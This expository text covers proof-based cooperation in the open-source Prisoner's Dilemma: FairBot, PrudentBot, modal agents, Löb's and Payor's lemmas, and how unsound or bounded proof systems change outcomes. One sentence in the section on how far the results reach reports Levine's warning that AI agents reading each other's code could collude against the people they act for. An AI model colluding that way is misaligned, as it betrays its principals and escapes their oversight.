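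Philosophers call a conditional with a logically impossible antecedent a counterpossible. A deterministic agent needs one to evaluate each action it doesn't take. Some counterpossibles seem sensible. Soares and Fallenstein point out that we can picture how internet cryptography would fail if P equalled NP (if every problem whose solutions are quick to check were also quick to solve), and that we could still picture this after a proof that P and NP differ. But in pure logic every counterpossible is true, so none is better than another.

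They also considered drawing a graph in which the agent's algorithm is a single node, with arrows to everything that depends on it, and changing that node's value to see what follows. Drawing the graph is difficult because someone would have to recognise the algorithm even when it is written in another programming language, or when an opponent copies it 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. Proof search avoids this difficulty because a proof about the whole universe program covers the agent wherever it occurs.

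The protection for proof search, however, applies only when an agent reasons about itself. Soares and Fallenstein use proof-based UDT to find the best action for a different program, one that always returns Low. The actions High, Med and Low pay 3, 2 and 1. PA proves that this program does not return Med, so it also proves that if the program returns Med, the payoff is 3. If the search considers Med before High, it reports Med as the program's best option. No contradiction blocks the proof, because the program's output does not depend on what PA proves about it. It is unclear what it would mean for such a program to "choose" High, and Soares and Fallenstein ask whether a rock with "Low" written on it would count as an agent.

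An agent can also do worse because of other players, even when all its proofs are genuine. Soares and Fallenstein describe a game, due to Slepnev, in which a human and a UDT agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, both get nothing. The agent can simulate the human completely. The human knows only that the agent is a very good predictor, and writes 9. The agent foresees this and correctly proves that 1 is the best reply. It would have done better if it had been unable to predict the human.

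Even two nearly identical agents can fail to coordinate. Suppose two chicken-rule agents play the Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as before. In step 1, the first agent checks for a proof that it does not defect, then for a proof that it does not cooperate. The second makes the same checks in the opposite order. In a model where PA is inconsistent, everything is provable, so each agent takes whichever action it checks first. The first defects and gets 3, and the second cooperates and gets 0. PA proves only what holds in all models, including this one. So the only payoff it could prove for the first agent's defection is 3, and the only one it could prove for the second agent's cooperation is 0.

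The first agent never reaches step 3. If it did, it would defect, because it has recorded a payoff of 3 for defecting. Since PA is sound, it would actually receive 3, which requires the second agent to cooperate. But the second agent does not cooperate, because it has recorded a payoff of at most 0 for cooperating, and defecting always yields at least 1. The first agent therefore breaks down in step 2 without choosing an action, although either agent would have cooperated with an exact copy of itself.

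## When can two programs that read each other's code trust each other to cooperate?

The two chicken-rule agents failed to cooperate because they made their checks in different orders. A program written for the Prisoner's Dilemma can avoid that failure by tying its move directly to its opponent's. It needs a condition for cooperating that as many willing partners as possible can meet but no defector can. An agent is unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, and so never gets the payoff of 0.

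### CliqueBot

The simplest condition is that the two programs have identical source code. R. Preston McAfee in 1984 and J. V. Howard in 1988 each described a program that compares its opponent's source code with its own, cooperates if the two match, and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. It obtains its own source code by quining, a technique that lets a program refer to its own text, much as the diagonal lemma lets a sentence refer to itself. Two copies of CliqueBot cooperate with each other, and no program can exploit CliqueBot, because it cooperates only with exact copies of itself.

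Moshe Tennenholtz reached the same program in 2004 by asking what happens when each player submits a program instead of a move. If one player submits CliqueBot, the other does best by submitting it too, because CliqueBot defects against any program with different text. Such a program earns at most 1, while a copy earns 2. Two copies of CliqueBot are therefore a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs, which is now called a program equilibrium.

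But CliqueBot is brittle. Howard wrote his version in BASIC, and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues (2014) point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner’s Dilemma via Löb’s Theorem* that the two programs would have defected against each other, though they express the same idea. Even two programs with the same code would defect if the code were laid out differently. An author could add a list of other acceptable programs, but the list would cover only partners the author had already thought of.

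### FairBot and the Löbian circle

FairBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent does, looks at what the opponent does instead of how its code reads. Write X(Y) for "X cooperates with Y". Then FairBot's definition is

FairBot(X) ↔ □X(FairBot).

Vladimir Slepnev showed in an unpublished draft that two FairBots cooperate with each other. The result is not obvious, because each cooperates only if it finds a proof that the other does, so mutual cooperation and mutual defection both look stable. For two identical copies, the proof takes one step. Let A be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". By FairBot's definition, PA proves □A → A, so by Löb's theorem PA proves A.

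That proof relies on the players being identical, a case CliqueBot already handles. Barasz and colleagues therefore give a second proof for two separately written programs, FairBot₁ and FairBot₂. Let A be "FairBot₁ cooperates with FairBot₂" and B be "FairBot₂ cooperates with FairBot₁". Every line of this proof is a theorem of PA.

1. □A → B and □B → A, from the definitions of the two programs.
2. (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by putting the two halves of line 1 together.
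3. □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B), because a proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each.
4. □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), from lines 2 and 3.
5. A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem.

This is called a Löbian circle. It requires only line 1 from each program, so the programs can differ in language, layout, how they encode proofs, and even which proof systems they use. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* shows that FairBots with a limit on proof length also cooperate once the limit is large enough.

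Two FairBots cooperate, although mutual defection looked just as stable, because FairBot needs a proof in order to cooperate and defects by default. Under the reverse rule, a program defects if it proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates. The same five-line proof then shows that two such programs defect.

One of FairBot's two virtues depends on the soundness of PA, but its cooperation with another FairBot does not. Line 5 establishes that PA proves B. FairBot₁ searches for a proof of B, so it finds one and cooperates, and FairBot₂ does the same with A. Their cooperation makes the theorems true. One can also argue that the theorems must be true because PA is sound, but the result does not require that assumption.

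Unexploitability does need soundness. FairBot cooperates with X only if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. If PA could prove a false statement of this kind, FairBot would cooperate with a defector. We can rule this out by assuming that PA is sound, but PA itself cannot rule it out for every opponent. To prove that X does not exploit FairBot, PA would have to prove □X(FairBot) → X(FairBot), and by Löb's theorem it can do this only if it can already prove that X cooperates with FairBot.

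### PrudentBot

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, a program that cooperates with everyone, and so gets 2 when it could have had 3. Barasz and colleagues caution against counting this in FairBot's favor, because it is too easy to picture the opponent as a trusting person. They give a deliberately silly example. Someone with a cold would rather stay at home than infect other people. The virus could mutate into something that would put the patient in hospital, with some risk of a wider outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. On paper the patient is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a CooperateBot, yet nobody thinks the patient should go out and spread the virus in return for its not mutating.

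They therefore define PrudentBot, which cooperates with X exactly if both of these hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

The DefectBot test screens out opponents that would cooperate whatever they faced. CooperateBot fails it, so PrudentBot defects and collects 3. With payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0 as before, the program in each row earns the following against the program in each column:

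| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

The test has to use PA+1 because PA does not prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. FairBot defects there exactly if PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates, which is equivalent to the consistency of PA (¬□⊥). PA+1 proves that PA is consistent, so it also proves that FairBot defects. Similarly, PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, and PA does not.

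PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can check that proof. Within PA, the DefectBot test can therefore be dropped from PrudentBot's definition, which leaves PrudentBot(FairBot) ↔ □FairBot(PrudentBot). FairBot's definition gives FairBot(PrudentBot) ↔ □PrudentBot(FairBot), and it follows by Löb's theorem that the two cooperate. Two PrudentBots cooperate by the same argument.

If PrudentBot used PA for both conditions, it would defect against its own copy. To cooperate, it would need a PA proof that the copy defects against DefectBot. The copy does defect, but only because a proof search fails, and PA cannot prove that the search fails. Using PA+1 for both conditions causes the same problem, because PA+1 cannot prove that a search for PA+1 proofs fails. PrudentBot therefore has to use a stronger system to check how its opponent plays against DefectBot than it uses for the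 other condition.

PrudentBot and FairBot would defect against each other if PrudentBot checked only that PA has no proof that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot, instead of requiring a proof that the opponent defects against DefectBot. FairBot would pass this check, but PA cannot prove that it passes, so FairBot could never prove that this version of PrudentBot cooperates.

PrudentBot can cooperate with more programs, and remain just as safe, if it uses a theory stronger than PA+1 to test whether they defect against DefectBot. A commenter on *Is there only one FairBot* describes a program that cooperates with X if PA proves that PA proves that X cooperates. Applying the soundness of PA twice shows that this program is unexploitable, and it cooperates with itself. PrudentBot defects against it because PA+1 does not prove that the program defects against DefectBot. That defection is equivalent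 to ¬□□⊥, the consistency of PA+1. A PrudentBot that ran its DefectBot test in PA+2 would cooperate with the program.

### Modal agents

FairBot and PrudentBot belong to a large family, the modal agents. A modal agent's move depends only on what is provable about its opponent's moves, against the agent itself and against simpler modal agents. A formula of provability logic sums up the dependence, and in that formula every mention of the opponent's moves must stand inside a box. PrudentBot's formula is

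PrudentBot(X) ↔ □X(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬X(DefectBot)).

The last part expresses provability in PA+1, because PA+1 proves a statement exactly when PA proves that ¬□⊥ implies it. Agents that consult no third party, such as FairBot and DefectBot, have rank 0. PrudentBot consults DefectBot, so it has rank 1. Ranks prevent two agents from consulting each other as third parties.

The boxes make every match between modal agents well defined. Without boxes, if two programs each copy the other's move, both definitions reduce to A ↔ B, which mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy. If one copies and the other does the opposite, no pair of moves satisfies both definitions. With modal agents, we can substitute one agent's formula into the other's to get a single equation for the move, with the unknown always inside a box. The fixed-point theorem that determined the choices of modal UDT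 then determines the move.

Modal agents' moves against each other depend only on their formulas. A modal agent also treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they behave alike against everyone. CliqueBot is not a modal agent, because it cooperates with its own text but defects against a reworded version, even if PA proves that the two behave alike.

A modal agent such as PrudentBot must appeal to a third party in order to cooperate with FairBot while defecting against CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues prove that if PA proves that a rank-0 agent X (one that makes no such appeal) cooperates with FairBot, then X also cooperates with CooperateBot. Given a proof that X cooperates with FairBot, PA can verify that FairBot will find it, and so proves that FairBot cooperates with X. PA also proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X. Since X's choice depends only on what is provable about its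 opponent's move against X, it must make the same choice against both.

### Computing a match

The fixed-point theorem guarantees an answer, and a simple way to find it uses a row of worlds numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on. At each world, □S is true exactly when S is true at every lower-numbered world. World 0 has nothing below it, so every boxed statement is true there, even □⊥. At every other world □⊥ is false, so □□⊥ is true only at worlds 0 and 1.

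The low worlds correspond to the non-standard models in which PA, or a slightly stronger theory, seems to be inconsistent. A statement about a match between modal agents is a theorem of PA if and only if it is true at every world. The agents' actual behavior matches the values at high-numbered worlds, where the values have stopped changing, because □⊥, □□⊥ and so on are all false in reality.

To work out what happens when FairBot plays PrudentBot, we also need FairBot's move against DefectBot. FairBot cooperates with DefectBot exactly when □⊥ holds, so it cooperates at world 0 and defects from world 1 on. FairBot passes PrudentBot's DefectBot test at a given world if the statement "if PA is consistent, FairBot defects against DefectBot" holds at all lower worlds. The statement holds at world 0 because PA is not consistent there, and at every later world because FairBot defects. FairBot therefore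 passes the test at every world.

At world 0 both agents cooperate, because every box is true. At world 1 FairBot cooperates because PrudentBot cooperates at world 0. PrudentBot also cooperates at world 1, because FairBot cooperates at world 0 and the DefectBot test is positive. The same reasoning applies at every later world. Both agents therefore cooperate in reality, and PA proves that they do.

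The row is different against the faulty PrudentBot that uses PA for both conditions. It checks whether "FairBot defects against DefectBot" holds at all lower worlds, without assuming consistency, and that statement is false at world 0.

| | World 0 | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot against DefectBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |
| FairBot against PrudentBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
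| PrudentBot against FairBot | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates | cooperates |
| FairBot against the PA-only version | cooperates | cooperates | defects | defects |
| PA-only version against FairBot | cooperates | defects | defects | defects |

The faulty version defects from world 1 onward, and FairBot defects from world 2 onward. The calculation always stops, because a boxed statement can change from true to false going up the row but never back, and once two neighbouring worlds agree on every boxed statement, all later worlds agree with them. A match with five boxed statements needs about six worlds. LaVictoire and colleagues wrote a Haskell program that works out such matches efficiently, although the proof searches it replaces could take impossibly long.

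### Is there a best agent?

PrudentBot has the best score in every column of the payoff table, but no agent can be best against every opponent. For any agent X, someone can write a program that defects against X and cooperates with everyone else. Such an opponent may seem contrived, since its choice depends on X's identity. Barasz and colleagues found three obstacles to excluding opponents like this by restricting the contest to modal agents.

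TrollBot is a modal agent that cooperates with X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with DefectBot. It therefore cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against PrudentBot, which defects against DefectBot. More generally, if two modal agents make different moves against at least one modal opponent, some modal agent cooperates with one of them and defects against the other, so neither can do at least as well as the other against every opponent.

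JustBot cooperates with X exactly if PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot. A program can easily exploit JustBot by cooperating with FairBot's exact text and defecting against everything else, which earns it a payoff of 3 against JustBot every time. That program is not a modal agent, and no modal agent can distinguish JustBot from FairBot. A measure of quality that considers only modal opponents would therefore rate the two equally, even though only JustBot can be exploited.

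The remaining obstacle is that a modal agent can see only a limited way up the row of worlds. Write □ᴷ⊥ for ⊥ with K boxes in front. For each number K there is an agent with the definition

WaitFairBot_K(X) ↔ ¬□ᴷ⁺¹⊥ ∧ □(¬□ᴷ⊥ → X(WaitFairBot_K)).

In reality the first part is true, so the agent acts like a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+K. At worlds 0 to K the first part is false, and the agent defects as DefectBot does. Ordinary FairBot never cooperates with it, because a theorem of PA has to hold at every world, including world 0. A FairBot that searches in PA+(K+1) does cooperate with it, but not with WaitFairBot_(K+1). Any modal agent that defects against DefectBot starts doing so at some finite world, so it misses mutual cooperation with every WaitFairBot that keeps defecting beyond that world.

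Barasz and colleagues leave open whether some weaker standard of optimality would work. They suggest that PrudentBot may be good enough in practice, because likely opponents either ignore predictions or respond to them sensibly, and a TrollBot is unlikely to arise by itself. This is plausible, but they don't formalize it. Other games look no easier. In matching pennies, one player wins if the two moves match and the other wins if they differ. *Modal Combat for games other than the prisoner’s dilemma* proves that this game has no Nash equilibrium when modal agents play it, even if the players may choose their agents at random.

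### Payor's lemma

Löb's theorem makes FairBot's cooperation provable, but few people find the proof intuitive. It depends on an auxiliary sentence, B ↔ (□B → A), which has nothing to do with the game. In *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* (2023), Andrew Critch proved cooperation in a group by another route, using a lemma due to James Payor:

If PA proves □(□x → x) → x, then PA proves x.

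The proof is short enough to give in full.

1. x → (□x → x), which is true whatever x is.
2. □x → □(□x → x), by necessitation and distribution from line 1.
3. □(□x → x) → x, the assumption.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), by necessitation from line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

Critch counts about six lines for this proof, compared with about eighteen for one that begins by deriving Löb's theorem. The lemma uses neither an auxiliary sentence nor internal necessitation (□A → □□A), so it holds in much weaker logics than provability logic, as *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma* points out.

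To apply it, let x be "everyone in the group cooperates". *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* describes □x → x as a kind of trustworthiness, meaning that if the group verifies that it will cooperate, it does. Critch's agents each cooperate if they can prove that the group is trustworthy in this sense. If all of them can prove it, they all cooperate. This is the assumption in line 3, and x then follows in line 6, so everyone cooperates. His theorem covers three agents, each with its own extension of PA, where □x means that all three systems prove x.

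Payor's follow-up, *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* (2023), gives a version for two agents. Agent A cooperates if it proves □A → B, meaning "if I provably cooperate, you cooperate". Agent B is an ordinary FairBot, which cooperates if it proves A. □A → B follows directly from B's definition, so A proves it immediately and cooperates. B then proves that A cooperates, so B cooperates too.

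A reader of Critch's post worried about the "if" in □x → x. In ordinary logic this conditional is true whenever □x is false, so an agent that proved that no argument for cooperation exists would cooperate for that reason, which would be strange and self-destructive. The reply was that this never happens, because PA cannot prove that any statement is unprovable without proving its own consistency.

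Agents of this kind are still unexploitable only if PA is sound. Suppose A cooperates exactly if PA proves □A → B. If A cooperates, then PA can prove that it does, because PA can verify the proof of □A → B. PA can therefore prove □A, and from □A and □A → B it proves B. So A cooperates only if PA proves that B does, but whether B actually cooperates still depends on whether PA's theorems are true.

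While writing his follow-up, Payor noticed that his constructions closely resemble Löb's theorem, and he used one of them to derive it. *Is there only one FairBot* shows that in provability logic his rule, A ↔ □(□A → B), is equivalent to FairBot's, A ↔ □B. Substituting □B for A in Payor's rule gives □B ↔ □(□□B → B), which is a theorem of provability logic. □B is therefore a solution to Payor's rule, and by the fixed-point theorem it is the only one, so the two programs make the same move in every match.

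Payor's lemma changes the argument for cooperation. *Payorian cooperation is easy with Kripke frames* (2026) finds that ruling out defection requires going two worlds deep with Payor's rule and four with a proof that uses Löb's auxiliary sentence. Two worlds correspond to one player imagining the other, who is imagining the first. The lemma's weaker logical requirements may matter more than the shorter argument. The equivalence between the two rules depends on Löb's theorem, so it can fail for agents that hold probabilistic beliefs instead of proving theorems. *Comparing Payor & Löb* (2025) argues that Payor's lemma is the better candidate for such agents, but does not give a decision procedure for them.

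### How far the results reach

All of these programs receive their opponent's true source code and know that it is true, which nobody could be sure of in most real dealings. A player could show one program and run another, and a proof about the published code would then not establish what the running program does, however sound the logic. LaVictoire and colleagues grant that such access would be unusual even among artificial agents. They defend it as a limiting case because players normally know something about each other, which game theory often leaves out. That is a fair reason to study the extreme case, but it gives no estimate of how much cooperation survives when the code is only partly visible or possibly forged.

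Barasz and colleagues ask whether their theorems imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma, and answer "In a word, no, not yet." The theorems assume that the agents exchange code, and the computations might be intractably long even for versions that limit the search. Barasz and colleagues see only the slightest analogy with people's ability to read each other. They think governments and corporations may be a closer match, but that applying the theorems to them would not be straightforward either.

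Instead of searching for a proof, a program can simulate its opponent and respond to the result. It must act without simulating with some small probability, so that two such programs don't simulate each other forever. Levine reports that proponents consider this more robust than the Löbian approach, which relies on proof search. Levine also warns that AI agents that can read each other's code could also use this ability to collude against the people they act for.

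Even with perfect access to each other's code, the results cover only a game with two players and one obviously good joint outcome. If there are several good outcomes, programs like FairBot and PrudentBot must bargain over which to aim for, and their definitions don't specify how. Barasz and colleagues list a harder case among their open problems, in which three agents who can read each other's code must divide a fixed prize and lose it unless a majority agrees on the split.

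## What goes wrong when a reasoner is unsound rather than merely limited?

FairBot misses mutual cooperation with every WaitFairBot because PA cannot prove enough, but everything PA does prove is true. An unsound proof system proves some falsehoods. It may still be consistent, or it may contradict itself and so prove everything. These two defects do different kinds of damage to both FairBot and the chicken-rule agent, which immediately takes any action it proves it will not take.

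The system S, which is PA with the added axiom □⊥ ("PA is inconsistent"), is consistent but unsound. A contradiction in PA would yield a PA proof of anything, so S proves □A for every statement A. An agent that reasons in S therefore concludes that every search for a PA proof will succeed.

### Missing truths and the default move

Let X be an agent that ignores its opponent and cooperates if and only if PA proves a contradiction. PA is consistent, so X defects against everyone. PA cannot prove that X defects, because that would amount to proving its own consistency.

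An ordinary FairBot, which searches for proofs in PA, finds no proof that X cooperates, so it defects and each side gets 1. It doesn't need a proof that X defects, because it defects whenever it finds no proof of cooperation. A gap in what PA can prove can therefore make FairBot miss a chance for mutual cooperation, but can't make it cooperate with a defector.

This safety comes from FairBot's default move as well as from the soundness of PA. Suppose a program instead cooperates unless PA proves that its opponent defects. Against X it finds no such proof, so it cooperates and gets 0, although PA has proved nothing false. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, warn against treating a failure to find a proof of a statement as a proof of its negation.

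Failing to prove truths can also stop an agent from cooperating when its design seems to favor cooperation. *Yet More Modal Combat* describes an agent with a weaker and a stronger proof system. The agent defects if the weaker system proves that its opponent cooperates. Otherwise, it cooperates if the stronger system proves that the opponent cooperates. The design is meant to exploit CooperateBot without PrudentBot's check of how the opponent would treat DefectBot.

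Suppose the weaker system is PA and the opponent is an ordinary FairBot. FairBot cooperates only if it proves that the other agent cooperates, so it must prove that PA has no proof of FairBot's cooperation. A commenter points out that this would require a proof that PA is consistent. FairBot has no such proof, so both agents defect.

Giving FairBot a stronger system T does not help. If T were inconsistent, FairBot would cooperate with everyone, and PA could prove that it did. To rule out a PA proof of FairBot's cooperation, T would therefore have to prove its own consistency, which no consistent system of this kind can do.

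The chicken-rule agent stops without choosing if its system proves no payoff for some action. A reader of *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* proposed adding a temporary axiom that if the agent takes such an action, its payoff is 0. Slepnev agreed that this would work, but was reluctant to call the resulting agent optimal, because universes with unprovable payoffs often come from games in which the players differ. The axiom is also risky because, although it is trivially true if the agent avoids the action (its "if" part is then false), it is false if the agent takes the action and receives something other than 0.

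### A consistent FairBot that cooperates with a defector

Now let FairBot search for proofs in S instead of PA, and let it play against X.

1. S proves □⊥, because this is one of its axioms.
2. S proves that X cooperates if and only if □⊥ holds, from the definition of X.
3. S therefore proves that X cooperates with FairBot.
4. FairBot finds this proof and cooperates.
5. PA is in fact consistent, so X defects.

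FairBot gets 0 and X gets 3. S is consistent and proves that X cooperates, so it does not also prove that X defects, and FairBot would find no contradiction however long it searched. Consistency rules out a false theorem only if the system can prove that theorem's negation.

FairBot makes the same mistake against TrollBot, so the problem is not limited to X, which may look too contrived to matter. TrollBot cooperates exactly if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with DefectBot. For any statement, S proves that PA proves it, so S proves that TrollBot cooperates, and FairBot therefore cooperates with TrollBot. But FairBot actually defects against DefectBot, because S is consistent and does not prove that DefectBot cooperates. PA therefore does not prove that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, and TrollBot defects.

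Opponents also have more to gain from FairBot's unsoundness than from its limits. When FairBot defects because it fails to prove something true, an opponent that also defects gets only 1, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation. An opponent that knows of a false theorem in FairBot's system can get 3, so whoever writes the opponent has a motive to look for such theorems and build a program around one.

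### How much soundness does FairBot need?

The claim that X cooperates is a Sigma-1 sentence, since it states that a certain proof exists. X exploits the fact that S is not Sigma-1 sound. The same construction works for any false Sigma-1 theorem. An opponent that cooperates if and only if the theorem is true will defect, while FairBot cooperates. FairBot therefore needs a system that is at least Sigma-1 sound.

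Against modal agents, which act only on what is provable about their opponents, Sigma-1 soundness is also enough. *Yet More Modal Combat* first requires proof systems that never prove anything false, then adds that a weaker condition might be enough. A commenter suggests Δ2-soundness. A Δ2 statement can be written both as "for every n there is an m that passes a certain test" and as "there is an n such that every m passes a certain test", where a machine can carry out each test. Any claim that a modal agent cooperates is a Δ2 statement.

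For a system that includes PA, Σ1-soundness implies Δ2-soundness. Suppose the system proves a false statement of the form "for every n there is an m that passes the test for n". The statement fails for some n, say 7. The system also proves "there is an m that passes the test for 7", which is a false Σ1 sentence. A Σ1-sound system therefore proves no false statement of this form.

Barasz and colleagues allow more opponents than this, because their agents are formulas of arithmetic, which need not correspond to anything a computer could run. Suppose FairBot searches for proofs in PA plus the axiom "PA is not Sigma-1 sound", a false axiom that leaves the system itself Sigma-1 sound. An agent that cooperates exactly if the axiom is true will exploit this FairBot. To be unexploitable by every formula of arithmetic, FairBot needs a fully sound proof system. Levine assumes that PA proves only true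 facts about the outputs of the programs in question, a form of the soundness assumption that fits any choice of opponents.

If every program halts, the proof system needs only to be consistent, not sound. Barasz and colleagues remark that a FairBot with a limit on proof length and a consistent proof system cooperates only when the cooperation is mutual. If the opponent defects, its run ends after finitely many steps, and the system can prove that it defects by tracing them. A proof that the opponent cooperates would then contradict this proof. For example, suppose X looks for a contradiction only among PA proofs of up to a million symbols. S can check those proofs one by one and prove that the search fails. S can be wrong only about searches that never end.

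Duclaux and colleagues prove that DupocBot, the FairBot with a length limit, is unexploitable, and they checked the proof with the Lean proof assistant. They assume full soundness, but consistency would have been enough for this result because their programs always halt.

An agent with sound logic can still make mistakes if it has the wrong information about its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues also describe a version of DupocBot that receives only a probability distribution over the programs it might be facing. It cooperates if the programs it has proved cooperative have enough total probability. Its proofs are all correct, but the actual opponent may be a program it has not proved cooperative, so it can cooperate with a defector.

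### A chicken-rule agent that ignores the payoffs

Suppose a chicken-rule agent A uses S to choose between actions 1 and 2. It first checks whether S proves A ≠ 1, then whether S proves A ≠ 2. It considers payoffs only if S proves neither.

1. S proves that S proves everything, because S proves □⊥ and includes PA.
2. In particular, S proves that S proves A ≠ 1.
3. S therefore proves A = 1, because the agent takes action 1 if its first check finds a proof.
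4. From A = 1, S proves A ≠ 2.
5. S is consistent and proves A = 1, so it does not prove A ≠ 1. The agent's first check finds nothing.
6. The second check finds the proof from line 4, and the agent takes action 2.

The agent chooses without considering the payoffs. In Newcomb's problem, where action 1 is taking one box and action 2 is taking both, it takes both and gets $1,000. If it makes its checks in the opposite order, the same argument leads it to take one box and get $1,000,000.

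A commenter on *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* showed a general form of this argument: if a system is consistent but proves its own inconsistency, an agent with two actions takes the one it checks second.

Not every unsound system has this effect on a two-action agent. If we replace the axiom of S with "PA+1 is inconsistent", which is also a false Sigma-1 sentence, the new system does not prove its own inconsistency, so an agent with two actions gets past both checks and takes one box in Newcomb's problem. An agent with three actions always takes the one it checks third. FairBot is more vulnerable, since an opponent that cooperates if and only if PA+1 is inconsistent will exploit it straight away.

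Modal UDT, which tries outcomes from best to worst and has no explicit chicken rule, also fails when it searches for proofs in S. In Newcomb's problem, the best outcome on its list is $1,001,000. Suppose it first considers taking one box. S proves that every search in S succeeds, and therefore that the agent takes one box at this first step. The actual search finds no proof that taking one box leads to $1,001,000, because S proves that it leads to $1,000,000 instead. But S proves that taking both boxes leads to $1,001,000, since it proves that the agent won't take both. The agent takes both because of this proof and gets $1,000. The proof gave a false prediction about the action the agent took, which can't happen in a sound system.

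### Cooperation between incompatible systems

Using S exposes FairBot to defectors, but Barasz and colleagues remark that a FairBot using S still cooperates with one using PA+1, even though the two systems contradict each other about whether PA is consistent.

They cooperate because both systems include PA. Let A be "the FairBot using S cooperates with the other" and B be "the FairBot using PA+1 cooperates with the other". If PA proves B, then so does S, and the first FairBot cooperates. If PA proves A, then so does PA+1, and the second FairBot cooperates. PA can verify both of these facts, so it proves

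- □B → A
- □A → B

These are the two premises of the Löbian circle. The rest of that argument takes place in PA, which proves that both agents cooperate. Each FairBot can find this proof in its own system without using its additional axiom. The general condition is that Löb's theorem holds in some shared system, that both agents' systems prove everything the shared system proves, and that the shared system can prove that they do.

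The FairBot that uses S also cooperates with PrudentBot. PrudentBot cooperates only if PA+1 proves that its opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+1 proves that PA is consistent and therefore, by the argument from Gödel's second theorem, that S is consistent. A consistent S does not prove that DefectBot cooperates, so PA+1 proves that this FairBot defects against DefectBot. Cooperation then follows from the Löbian circle.

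A false axiom can still prevent cooperation if an agent uses the axiom to screen its opponents. Suppose PrudentBot runs its DefectBot test in S instead of PA+1. An ordinary FairBot cooperates with DefectBot if and only if PA proves a contradiction, and S proves that PA does prove one. S therefore proves that FairBot cooperates with DefectBot, which is false, so FairBot fails the test. This PrudentBot defects against every ordinary FairBot, and against a copy of itself for a similar reason.

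Adding axioms cannot repair S either. PA cannot prove its own consistency, and PA+1 supplies that missing truth, but adding the same truth to S produces a contradiction. S can become sound only by dropping an axiom, which an agent whose system is merely incomplete never has to do.

### A contradiction in the system

If FairBot's system is inconsistent, it proves that every opponent cooperates, so FairBot cooperates with all of them, just as CooperateBot does. DefectBot then gets 3 against FairBot, which did not happen when FairBot used S.

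An ordinary FairBot still cooperates with the inconsistent FairBot, because PA can check the contradiction and prove that its opponent will cooperate. But the inconsistent FairBot also cooperates with DefectBot, so PA+1 cannot prove that it defects against DefectBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against the inconsistent FairBot and gets the payoff of 3.

A chicken-rule agent with an inconsistent system proves that it will not take the first action it checks, so it takes that action. In Newcomb's problem, such an agent gets $1,000,000 if it checks one-boxing first, while the same agent with the consistent system S gets $1,000. The inconsistent agent does better only because of the order in which it checks actions.

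Inconsistency is easier to detect than the defect in S. A contradiction has a finite proof, so a long enough search will find it. The axiom of S is false because a search for a contradiction in PA never ends, and no finite part of that search can show that it never ends.

The table compares PA, S and an inconsistent system that includes PA.

| Guarantee | PA: sound, misses truths | S: consistent, unsound | Inconsistent |
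|---|---|---|---|
| FairBot cooperates with an ordinary FairBot | yes | yes | yes |
| FairBot and PrudentBot cooperate with each other | yes | yes | no |
| FairBot cooperates with every WaitFairBot | no | no | yes |
| FairBot defects against DefectBot | yes | yes | no |
| FairBot is unexploitable by modal agents | yes | no | no |
| A length-limited FairBot is unexploitable by programs that halt | yes | yes | no, once the limit is large enough |
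| The chicken-rule agent takes one box, whatever the order of its checks | yes | no | no |

FairBot can miss chances to cooperate when its proof system fails to prove truths, and it can be exploited when the system falsely proves that an opponent cooperates. With a sound system, it never gets less than 1, however much the system fails to prove. The false axiom of S removes that guarantee, though it can also let FairBot cooperate with a partner that an ordinary FairBot would have missed. One such partner is an agent that cooperates exactly if PA is inconsistent or PA+1 is consistent. It does cooperate, because PA+1 is consistent. PA cannot prove that the agent cooperates, but S proves it immediately from its false axiom. An inconsistent FairBot also gains partners, including every WaitFairBot, but only because it cooperates with everyone.

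## What changes when agents can search only for short proofs?

A FairBot with no limit on its search could never run on a computer, because before defecting it would have to rule out infinitely many candidate proofs. DupocBot(k), the FairBot that considers only proofs of at most k symbols, can run. Because of the limit, it also needs only a consistent proof system, not a sound one, against opponents that halt. But two FairBots cooperate because of Löb's theorem, which does not hold for limited searches.

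### Why the ordinary theorem does not apply

The notation □[k]A means that A has a proof of at most k symbols. If A is the statement that DupocBot(k) cooperates with its own copy, then □[k]A → A follows from the program's code. Löb's theorem requires the stronger premise □A → A, which doesn't follow from the code because DupocBot(k) ignores any proof longer than k symbols.

For any fixed k, PA proves the weaker premise □[k]A → A for every statement A, even a false one. PA can check every string of up to k symbols. If one of them is a proof of A, then PA proves A, and the implication follows. If none is, PA proves that □[k]A is false, and the implication again follows. So if Löb's theorem held with □[k] in place of □, PA would prove every statement.

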